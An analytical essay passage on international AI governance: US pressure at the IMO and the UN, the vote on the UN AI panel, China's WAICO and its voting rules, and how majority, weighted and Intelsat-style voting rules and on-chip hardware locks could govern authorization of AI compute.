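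Shipowners still face regulation despite the delay, because the EU already charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants one global rule to replace such charges so that companies don't pay twice for the same emissions. By blocking the IMO, the United States may leave shipowners with several regional charges instead of one global charge.

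### Whether aid and threats win votes

The United States has long pressed other countries over their votes. Since the 1980s, Congress has required the State Department to report how often each country votes with the United States at the UN. Economists have tried to work out whether voting with the United States brings a country money or receiving money leads it to vote that way.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received before, during and after two-year terms in the Council's ten rotating seats. A country's vote is more valuable while it is on the Council. American aid rose by 59 percent during a country's term, and UN aid by 8 percent. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, and it disappeared after the country left. Most of the UN increase came through UNICEF, the children's agency,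 over which the United States has had great influence.

The timing makes it unlikely that Washington was simply giving aid to its friends, since a friendship is unlikely to strengthen and weaken in step with a two-year Council term. But Kuziemko and Werker did not show that the extra aid changed any country's vote. Countries also seek election to the Council, and the governments that win seats may be better at asking for aid. A vote among 15 members is worth much more than one among 193, so the 59 percent increase probably overstates what a great power would pay in a large assembly.

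In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele compared different types of American aid with the voting records of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, especially when the aid came as grants or as money paid directly into government budgets. Governments can spend that kind of money most freely, so it is the most useful for buying votes. The economists found no similar pattern for the other large Western donors.

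That result is more relevant to the question but harder to interpret. A new government that moves closer to Washington may get more aid and change its votes for the same reason. The measure of agreement also depends on which resolutions come up each year, and few governments have much at stake in most of them.

Open threats have a mixed record. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution against his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 to 9, with 35 states abstaining and 21 not voting. Some of those 56 states might have voted yes without the threat, but the majority was never in danger. At the IMO the threats were more specific, and the opponents needed only a postponement. Pressure seems able to move governments that do not care much about a question, but the evidence that it can break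 up a large and determined majority is much weaker.

### The UN panel of AI scientists

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created by consensus a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue, a regular meeting where governments discuss AI governance. The United States let that resolution pass without a vote, but on the same day it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

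Six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members, the American delegation did ask for a vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close ties to Russian state institutions. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

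Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, Newsday reported. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter and asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries.

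Governments cede very little authority to the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the panel's job as writing an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The 2025 resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and calls for a report that does not prescribe policy. The panel cannot make rules, inspect a laboratory or require a company to hand over information, and no government has to act on its conclusions. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not vote on behalf of their countries.

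The charge of overreach is therefore legally weak. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly start studies to promote international cooperation, and a report on published research is a modest use of that power. Lovelace may have had a better argument about where such a body could lead. A panel's conclusions can become the agreed starting point for a treaty, which makes it awkward for governments that dislike the treaty to dispute the science. Opponents of the Venezuelan proposal at Belgrade in 1980 had also objected to a request for studies because of what might follow.

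The vote does little to support her worry about authoritarian influence, since America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel along with Russia and China. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel joined an EU statement welcoming it. The UN says three of its offices and agencies, including UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese. Britain did share some of the concern about transparency, and asked the members to publish how they would write reports and handle disagreements.

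The United States also did not come close to breaking with the UN over its objection. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly agreed without a vote to appoint an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects UN management.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built an organization of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brazil and South Africa also signed. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World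 AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 signatories by November. The United States, Japan, India and the EU members stayed out.

WAICO's backers present it as a way to protect countries that other states have left out. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the developing countries of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Critics suspect it will mostly spread Chinese technology and standards. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, leaves the question open in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* but notes that most members have limited technology of their own.

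WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its main tasks are training, joint research, coordinating standards and matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them. It cannot license a model or stop a company from running one. Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law who has explained the founding agreement article by article, thinks WAICO might eventually adopt binding rules, which would carry some weight in UN discussions.

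A Council of all the members makes decisions. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and they must first try to reach consensus. If "every effort has been exhausted" without consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. China has no veto or extra votes, so its vote counts the same as Dominica's.

Magliveras calculates that any 13 of 29 members could carry a decision, which is slightly wrong. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so at least 20 members must attend. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because 13 is only 65 percent. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 abstained. The next table gives the figures for several sizes of membership.

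| Members | Must attend | Yes votes needed if only that many attend and all vote | Yes votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions could reduce the number of yes votes needed to well below 13. If "present and voting" excludes abstaining members, as it does at the OPCW, then 20 members could attend, 11 could abstain, and six yes votes would beat three no votes. Thirteen members also could not get their way against real opposition, since seven no votes would defeat them. In practice, a small group could decide for WAICO only if most of the others did not mind.

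His warning about the early days is more serious, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first country to ratify it (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026), so two more ratifications would bring WAICO into existence.

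Magliveras writes that with three members, two could meet and one could decide, but this is true only if the other member present abstains. If both vote, both must agree, and if all three attend, any two can outvote the third. Still, China and one partner could run the organization for as long as nobody else ratified. They could adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and decide which non-signatories to admit. Because later members would join after these decisions were made, states that care about the rules have a reason to ratify early.

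Money may matter more than votes in the long run. The Council will set members' dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and can also consider each country's wealth. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. China proposed the organization, hosts it and has by far the largest AI industry among the members, so its influence exceeds its single vote. Any member that feels exploited can leave with a year's notice, but a country that had come to rely on Chinese AI services through WAICO might find leaving quite difficult.

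### Bargaining, pressure and absence

Western governments got the most from bargaining on the cybercrime treaty, where they removed the speech offences and kept the human rights clause. The two-thirds rule let them credibly threaten to block the text, and a treaty on sharing evidence would be much less useful without the countries where the largest technology companies keep their data. But the negotiating sessions lasted almost two and a half years and ended in a treaty these governments had originally voted against. They also needed allies, and by 2024 most governments wanted some protection for human rights, even if they had also wanted a UN treaty.

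Pressure worked faster at the IMO, where in a year the opponents turned an approved framework into an outline with no targets. But the United States needed something to threaten with, in this case the ports, visas and contracts that shipping countries depend on. A procedural vote also helped by letting nervous governments avoid a clear choice. The United States may have to apply the same pressure again in April 2027. The cybercrime bargain gave Western states a text that includes their safeguards, whereas on shipping the opponents have so far won only time and a weaker starting point.

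The United States lost little by staying out of WAICO, which cannot bind a country that has not joined. The same was largely true of UNESCO, which the United States is leaving for the third time. Staying out of the shipping framework would have done little to protect American ships, because countries that applied the rules would have enforced them on those ships in their ports. An outsider also has no say over rules that later become standard. If companies across Asia and Africa build their systems to WAICO's specifications, American exporters may have to meet them too, as foreign companies often do with EU law.

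The United States did none of these things thoroughly on the UN panel. It let the founding resolution pass, then opposed the appointments after almost every other government had made up its mind. The vote put its objection on the record, which may have been its only purpose. A government that expects to reject a later treaty benefits from having said early that the UN should not write one.

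## Whether majority rule would protect an AI compute body or expose it to capture

A government risks little if it loses a vote over the UN's AI panel or in WAICO, but an AI compute body would decide whether machines could run. Majority rule there might protect members from a single dominant state, or it might let a coalition capture the body. It might also make little difference if the state with the chips could leave or ignore the result, so much depends on where the chips are.

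### Who has the compute

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. The research group Epoch AI has measured the two countries' shares in several ways. The middle row of the table comes from a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's October figures, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

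| What Epoch AI measured | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Computing power acquired | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power owned by companies | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% |

The rows measure different things. An American company can own a data centre abroad, and the ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. China's share is also larger when measured in chips instead of computing power. It has about 18 percent of the chips, but many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. The American lead is still growing, since 78 percent of the computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

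Single sites show an even wider gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. They estimated the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

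Their uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, but even 141,000 would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site's capacity will grow by roughly three-quarters by early 2028.

Most countries have very little AI computing power. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known site in operation.

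In a body with the UN's 193 members, the United States and China would together have about 1 percent of the votes and 90 percent of the computing power, based on the 2025 location figures. The mismatch at UNESCO was much smaller, since the United States paid a quarter of the dues when it left in 1984.

Companies own most of these machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held the 71 percent in the table, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many votes would therefore concern a company's application, which its home government might support or oppose.

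### What a majority could prevent

Today a government can allow almost any use of the chips on its territory without asking other governments. If a compute body worked as intended, even the United States would have to persuade dozens of other governments before anyone on its territory could run a very large computing job. This would matter most for uses that a government would rather not explain, such as preparing a cyberattack on a rival or building a system to keep itself in power.

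The protection would have gaps. Members would be voting on a description of a job, which could be false or incomplete. A company might train a model for drug research under a valid authorization, then use the same model to look for ways into other people's networks. Trager and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that using a model takes little computing power compared with building it, so some dangerous uses might be too small to fall under the body's authority. A majority could also approve something dangerous.

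States without frontier AI have good reasons to fear one country's dominance. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a cycle in which poorer countries have little part in writing the rules and depend on systems that foreign companies designed for other places. Only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide, so few African governments can expect to build a rival system soon.

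In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues that equal votes would give such states leverage and keep advanced nations from dominating AI governance. Huang is describing a much more powerful WAICO than the one founded in Shanghai. Huang, Okolo and Raji all write about AI governance in general, so the claim that poorer states would use their votes to stop dangerous workloads is an inference.

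Member governments might use their votes for purposes other than safety. Okolo and Raji want richer countries to share resources, and Huang's organization would run a joint pool of compute and a fund paid for by advanced members. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, focuses most on environmental damage, biased systems, unemployment, unequal access and threats to African values. Those are reasonable priorities for the continent, but a government that holds them might approve a risky training run in exchange for a data centre, or refuse a safe one because it would get no share of the benefits.

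The number of governments involved offers some protection by itself, because a secret is harder to keep when more governments share it. If a plan needs *n* governments and each independently has a probability *p* of keeping quiet, the probability that nobody talks is *pⁿ*.

| Governments in the plan | Each keeps quiet with probability 99% | Each keeps quiet with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
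| 97, a bare majority of 193 | 38% | Less than 1% |

Governments do not act independently of one another, and close allies may keep quiet together, but three governments can still hide a plan much more easily than 97 can. The earlier cases suggest the same. The United States published its threats over shipping a week before the vote, and the British and Russian arguments were public before the OPCW session.

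However, governments can help approve a plan without knowing what it is. A sponsor can approach them one at a time and give each a different reason to support it. If abstentions do not count, the sponsor may need far fewer than 97 votes.

Openness would also put honest applicants at risk. Members could not judge whether a job was dangerous without knowing what it was for and perhaps how the model worked, and that information might be enough for a government to copy valuable work. Trager and colleagues warned that states might try to use a monitoring organization to get at the technology of frontier laboratories.

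### How a coalition could capture the body

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. If those 179 countries made up the body and all voted, the autocracies could pass anything that needed a simple majority, but they would be 28 votes short of two-thirds. V-Dem does not rate many of the smallest states, and their votes could widen or erase this narrow majority. Weighting votes by population would strengthen the autocracies, because 74 percent of the world's people live in them.

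Phillips-Robins and his co-authors fear that authoritarian powers would use advanced AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also think such governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident. They want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains to build AI infrastructure.

But autocracies often disagree with each other. Saudi Arabia voted with Britain and the United States at the OPCW in 2018, and India, which Nord and colleagues classify as an autocracy, has stayed out of China's AI organization. Many autocratic governments also have as much reason as any democracy to fear a single dominant power. In addition, Blake and Payton found that the level of democracy among an organization's founding members had no significant effect on the voting rule they chose.

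A body open only to democracies would exclude China, the only other country with a large share of the compute. Its membership might also be unstable. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, so members would sooner or later have to decide whether to expel an ally.

Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Their measure of legislative constraints on the presidency fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century. This weakens the argument that American checks and balances are a safer control on American chips than a vote of foreign governments.

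Some votes might also be for sale. American aid to a country tends to rise while the country sits on the Security Council, and decisions about compute could be worth far more to an applicant than most UN resolutions are to a government. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Giving 50 governments a billion dollars each would cost about 7 percent of that, and a billion dollars is more than some small countries produce in a year. A company could also offer a data centre or cheap access to its models, which would look like ordinary investment.

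Buying a majority would still be difficult, because rivals could also make offers and any government that refused could expose the scheme. Without a compute body, an applicant has to win over only its own government.

Buying a refusal might be much cheaper. If the states that voted in April had decided on the shipping framework, opponents could have defeated it by getting 11 of its supporters to vote against it. If a compute body used a similar two-thirds rule, a rich company would probably get more for its money by holding up a competitor's job than by trying to buy approval for its own. This is an inference from the shipping vote, where the pressure came from a government rather than a company.

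A majority might also widen the body's mandate. At the OPCW, 82 states voted to give the staff a task that Russia said required an amendment. Members of a compute body might begin by checking workloads for danger, then make approval depend on a fee, a share of the computing time or the applicant's politics.

Huang would build in something similar from the start by attaching technology-sharing duties to licences for high-risk AI systems developed with public money. This would be capture if states had agreed only to a safety check and a later majority used the licences to obtain technology, but not if the founding treaty provided for it. The industrial states got rid of the seabed treaty's compulsory technology transfer in 1994, so they would probably look for this risk before joining.

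A completely fixed mandate would also work poorly, because the size of job that deserves attention will change as chips and methods improve. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new institutions, lists how to update a mandate among the open questions, along with whether to decide by consensus or simple majority. Huang suggests a general treaty followed by separate protocols, so that obligations could grow as states agreed to them. The OPCW's record is also mildly reassuring, since its members have not extended attribution to every country in the eight years since the vote.

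The states that voted no would not bear the main cost of a refusal. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. Their estimate concerns delays from slow permits and grid connections, but chips left idle until a vote would also earn nothing. A government with no data centres would lose none of this money. It might lose later benefits, such as a new medicine, but could easily overlook these when it voted.

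The owners' incentives are no better. A company and its home country collect most of the profit from a workload, while an accident could harm people in countries that had no share in it. Critics of majority rule may well be right that outsiders would be too quick to refuse, but so may supporters who say that owners are too quick to proceed. That is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to either group.

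### Whether the votes would matter

The United States is leaving UNESCO and never joined the seabed treaty, and it would have much more to lose by submitting to a compute body. Forethought notes in its survey that majority rule makes powerful states harder to recruit. LawAI adds that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

Based on the 2025 location figures, a body without the United States would cover about a quarter of the performance of the world's known AI clusters. If China were also absent, it would cover a tenth.

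A state could also stay in the body and run unauthorized jobs if the hardware did not prevent it. Outsiders would probably notice the building but might not find out about the job. Cottier and Bye could tell from water vapour and moving fans that buildings at Horinger were running, but neither sign shows what the chips are computing. Watching only the largest sites would not be enough. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so very large sites on Epoch AI's list account for only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute.

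There is some precedent for a leading state accepting limits. The United States could have set up a satellite communications system alone, but it chose to share control through an international organization, Intelsat. Forethought says the United States wanted the good publicity. The concession was small, because votes depended on how much each member used the system, and the United States needed only modest support from other members on important questions. Intelsat is therefore poor evidence that the United States would accept one vote among 193.

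The chance to restrain China would be a better reason for the United States to join. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China but that its leading laboratories are only six to nine months ahead. If that much more compute brings such a short lead, Washington may not want to rely on its chips alone. It might give up some freedom in return for Chinese restraint. But it could seek that restraint through a treaty with China, without joining a body that gives small states such as Nauru an equal vote.

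Other countries would have some leverage because no country makes advanced chips alone. Almost all advanced chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, which is how Epoch AI could trace them in customs records. A few places in the supply chain could therefore penalize those who defy the body, but most of its members could not.

Trade could give other states more influence. Under the scheme Trager and colleagues propose, a country might have to enact restrictions on AI trade with uncertified countries before it could be certified itself. A violator would then be punished unless members acted together to prevent it, whereas punishment usually requires joint action. This might work against a middling state, but many governments would hesitate to cut themselves off from the country that supplied most of their AI.

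A hardware lock would make the biggest difference, because a state could leave the body and still be unable to run large jobs on its existing chips. In the model by Daßler and his co-authors, such a lock would make *w*, the loss from leaving, very large for a country with three-quarters of the compute, and would raise the amount a majority could take from that country by just as much.

The same lock would therefore make the votes matter and make capture much more dangerous. The treaty could instead release a member's chips when that member left. The majority could then take no more than *θ*, the value of membership, but the body would have little power over a dominant state that was willing to leave. This is an inference from a model of international organizations in general. The United States would also have influence before the first vote, because American companies design most of the chips,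 and they or their government would have to agree to install the lock.

### Where the earlier cases stop being a guide

UNESCO's members passed texts, and the OPCW's investigators made findings. Governments could object to either and carry on much as before. A compute body would switch chips on or off, so its members would find it harder to compromise. UNESCO's negotiators could delete one clause of the Mass Media Declaration and keep another. Members of a compute body could approve a smaller job or require an on-site inspector, but they would eventually have to decide whether to let the chips run.

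Mistakes would also be harder to undo. UNESCO's members could adopt a new communication strategy in 1989 and gradually abandon the old programme. A trained model can be copied, so a later majority might not be able to undo an approval. It could reverse a refusal, but the applicant would already have been delayed.

Members of a compute body would also have to predict what a model might do before anyone had built it, whereas the OPCW's investigators examined cylinders and samples from attacks that had already happened. Honest governments could disagree widely about such predictions, which would make it harder to tell a captured vote from a bad forecast.

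A large assembly also could not easily handle the work. In 2018, the OPCW's members took four weeks from the formal request to meet for a single decision, and companies might apply for compute every week. The members would probably have to hand most applications to a small council or to the staff. Capture would then depend more on who chose the council than on the assembly's votes, and Russia's four lost elections show how thoroughly a majority can shut out a large minority.

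The International Seabed Authority most closely resembles a compute body because it was set up to license a physical activity. But its rules for commercial mining are still unfinished, so nobody knows how its members would vote on a valuable mine.

Better examples are hard to find because great powers have mostly agreed to majority rule where losing a vote would do them little harm. Forethought notes that states first accepted majority voting in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which had narrow powers, and that the strictest voting rules today usually apply to money, security or treaty changes. There are therefore almost no cases in which a majority of states directly controlled a great power's most valuable machines.

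## Voting rules for authorizing AI compute, compared with numbers

Because there are so few precedents, an invented case is the clearest way to compare voting rules. Suppose an AI compute body has 30 members. One of them, the dominant state, hosts 70 percent of the members' frontier compute. Eight allies depend on it for chips or protection and always vote with it. The other 21 members are unaligned and vote according to their own interests.

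| Group | Members | Share of compute | Allies of the dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant state | 1 | 70% | |
| Other states with large data centres | 3 | 10% each | 2 |
| States that supply chips or chipmaking equipment | 6 | Negligible | 1 |
| All other members | 20 | Negligible | 5 |

### Who can authorize a run and who can block one

If everyone votes, a proposal needs 16 votes to pass under simple majority, and 15 no votes block it because a tie fails. The dominant state and its allies have nine votes, so they need seven more to authorize a run. Under a two-thirds rule, they need 11 more to reach 20. Blocking a proposal then takes 11 no votes, two more than they have.

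The body could add chambers to the two-thirds rule, as at the Seabed Authority, so that more than half of any chamber can block a run. The four data-centre states would form one chamber, the six suppliers another and the remaining 20 members a third. The dominant state and its two allies would hold three of the four votes in the first chamber, so they could block a run that the other 27 members want. Four suppliers could likewise block a run that the dominant state wants. The 20 members in the third chamber would gain nothing, because they would need 11 votes to block a run there, and 11 no votes already block it under the two-thirds rule.

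Suppose a weighted voting system has 60 votes, half divided equally among members and half in proportion to their compute. The dominant state then has 22 votes, the other data-centre states have four each, and every other member has one.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Partners the dominant state needs to authorize a run | Partners it needs to block one | Unaligned states needed to block its run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
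| Simple majority | 16 of 30 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Two-thirds | 20 of 30 | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Two-thirds with chambers | 20 of 30, with no chamber opposed | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted, simple majority | 31 of 60 | 3 | 2 | They cannot |
| Weighted, two-thirds | 40 of 60 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

The figures are minimums, so they assume each side recruits the most useful partners first. With weighted votes and a simple majority, the dominant state and its allies have 36 votes and can authorize anything. Under the weighted two-thirds rule, they are four votes short, and the one unaligned data-centre state could supply all four. If votes were allocated by compute alone, the dominant state could pass the two-thirds mark by itself.

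Chambers give the unaligned suppliers the strongest check on the dominant state, but they also let the dominant state and two allies block every application from a rival. A two-thirds rule with equal votes is more even-handed, since the dominant state needs the votes of at least two unaligned members to block a rival.

### What six abstentions change

That protection weakens if abstentions do not count as votes, as was the case at the OPCW in 2018. If six unaligned members abstain, only 24 votes are cast, so the two-thirds threshold falls from 20 to 16 and the blocking minority from 11 to nine. The dominant state and its eight allies can then block any run by themselves. To authorize one, they need seven of the 15 remaining unaligned votes instead of 11 of 21.

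The dominant state would therefore benefit from persuading nervous governments to stay neutral, which is probably easier than winning their votes. The treaty could remove this advantage by requiring 20 yes votes no matter how many members abstain. A run would then need the support of 20 of the remaining 24 members, or 83 percent. Any applicant would find approval hard to get if many members regularly failed to attend.

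### Authorizing a run and halting one

So far the members have voted on whether a run may start. They might also need to stop one, for example if a model shows a dangerous ability during training. The results below assume that both decisions need a two-thirds majority and that every member votes.

| Members who want the run | If 20 votes are needed to authorize it | If it is under way and 20 votes are needed to halt it |
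|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | It goes ahead | It continues |
| 11 to 19 | It does not start | It continues |
| 10 or fewer | It does not start | It stops |

The dominant state needs 19 partners to start a run but only 10 to block a vote to halt one. It already has eight, so two unaligned governments can keep a run going even if the other 19 members consider it dangerous. The high threshold that restrains the dominant state when it wants to start a run therefore also protects it when others want to halt one.

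Members could instead require 20 votes to authorize a run and 11 to halt it. Any 11 states could then withdraw permission later, just as they could have refused it at the start. But 11 members might threaten to halt a valuable run unless the applicant paid them. As a compromise, 11 members could order a short pause that would end unless 16 confirmed it.

Another approach is to have each authorization expire after a fixed time, so that the run stops unless the applicant wins a new vote. If renewal needed 20 of the 30 votes, 11 members could end the run by withholding theirs. If it needed only 11, 20 members would have to withhold their votes, as many as it takes to halt a run under a two-thirds rule. In general, if renewal needs *k* votes, it takes 31 − *k* members to prevent it, so an expiry date restrains the dominant state only if the renewal threshold is high.

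At the World Trade Organization, by contrast, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, which the winner is unlikely to do, according to Forethought. A compute body could use a milder version of this rule for safety, under which an inspector's order to stop a run would stand unless 20 members voted to overturn it. The dominant state would then need 19 partners to continue the run, but inspectors would have much more power.

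### Intelsat's rule for one dominant member

In 1964 the founders of Intelsat, the satellite communications organization, also had to write voting rules for an organization with one dominant member. They based votes on each member's expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 percent, probably by mistake, because its figure for the later American minimum is much more consistent with 61.

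The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required members to try first to agree unanimously. If they failed, a majority of votes decided most questions, so the United States could win alone. But 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellites, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States started with 61 percent, so the threshold was 73.5 percent. The other members held the remaining 39 percent, so they could not pass any of these measures without the United States, and it needed at least 12.5 points from them.

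The European members together held 30.5 points. If they all refused to support Washington, Canada, Australia and Japan could offer only 8.5, which was not enough. After 60 days, however, the extra points Washington needed fell to 8.5 for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. Britain, with 8.4 points, had slightly too few to meet Washington's need alone.

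New members' original quotas could total no more than 17 percent, and existing members' quotas shrank to make room. The American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent, so the United States kept its majority on ordinary questions. But the quotas of Canada, Australia and Japan also shrank while the requirement stayed at 8.5, so the United States needed at least one more partner after the first new members joined.

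Intelsat's first agreement gave the United States a veto, quick decisions and an American company, Comsat, as manager. It gave American allies a say on the most important questions, access to the inventions and a promise to renegotiate. Forethought reports that members still took most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat itself. The allies had accepted a weak position for nine years because they expected the American lead in satellite technology to shrink. States without frontier AI might not accept a similar position while the American share of compute is growing.

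Intelsat's rule would do little to constrain the dominant state in the 30-member example. With votes based on compute, that state would have 70 percent and need another 12.5 points, but its two data-centre allies could supply 20. After 60 days, one ally's votes would be enough. At Intelsat, the rule gave Europe some influence because Washington needed votes from governments that could refuse. To have the same effect, a compute body would have to require some of the extra votes to come from unaligned members.

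Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes adapting Intelsat's model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and eight other founders would share 15 percent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the nine founders would have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision without later members. Leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If one government could use a switch alone, any founder could halt the project regardless of how the others voted.

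### How a vote could control the chips

Members could make a vote bind the hardware by sharing the secret key that produces the digital signature each chip checks for. Cryptographers can divide such a key into 30 shares so that any 20, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature. Alternatively, each member could have its own key and the chip could count signatures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using multiple signatures to divide control over starting a frontier training run.

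Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how the lock might work. Manufacturers would build thousands of small circuits into each chip, and each circuit would control some essential operation, such as routing data. The process has four steps:

1. A circuit starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends that number to the authorizers, who sign a licence for it.
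3. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance. The licence works only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse it.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left.

An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100.

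The design makes refusal the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection. Members would halt a run by withholding the next licence. If licences lasted several days, to guard against network failures, a dangerous run could continue for that long after members lost confidence in it.

Split keys would also change how abstentions count. Suppose the assembly uses the OPCW's rule and authorizes a run by 16 votes to eight, with six abstentions. The 16 winners would be four shares short of the 20 needed to unlock the chips, so four of the 14 members who didn't vote for the run would have to help. The treaty could oblige every member to sign after a valid vote, but a government that strongly opposed the run might refuse. It would be simpler for the assembly to require 20 yes votes too.

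When *k* of *n* votes are needed, *n − k* + 1 members can block authorization. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines similar locks, gives the number as *n − k*, which is one too few. If 20 of 30 votes are needed and 10 members refuse, the other 20 can still sign, so blocking takes 11. If 11 members lost their key shares and nobody had backups, the members could never authorize anything again.

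It also considers how to stop a few states from threatening to shut down everyone's chips. All the major powers would have to sign new rules, which might expire after three months, but a majority of them could extend the old rules if talks broke down. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some data centres on the old ones. Chips could also keep doing small or approved jobs after their permission expired, so that a deadlock over frontier training did not shut down a hospital's software, though this would be difficult to build into early versions.

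The hardware locks are not ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and four more years to deploy them widely. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that changing the built-in software on some existing chips could enable licensing within a year, but physical attacks could defeat the licensing.

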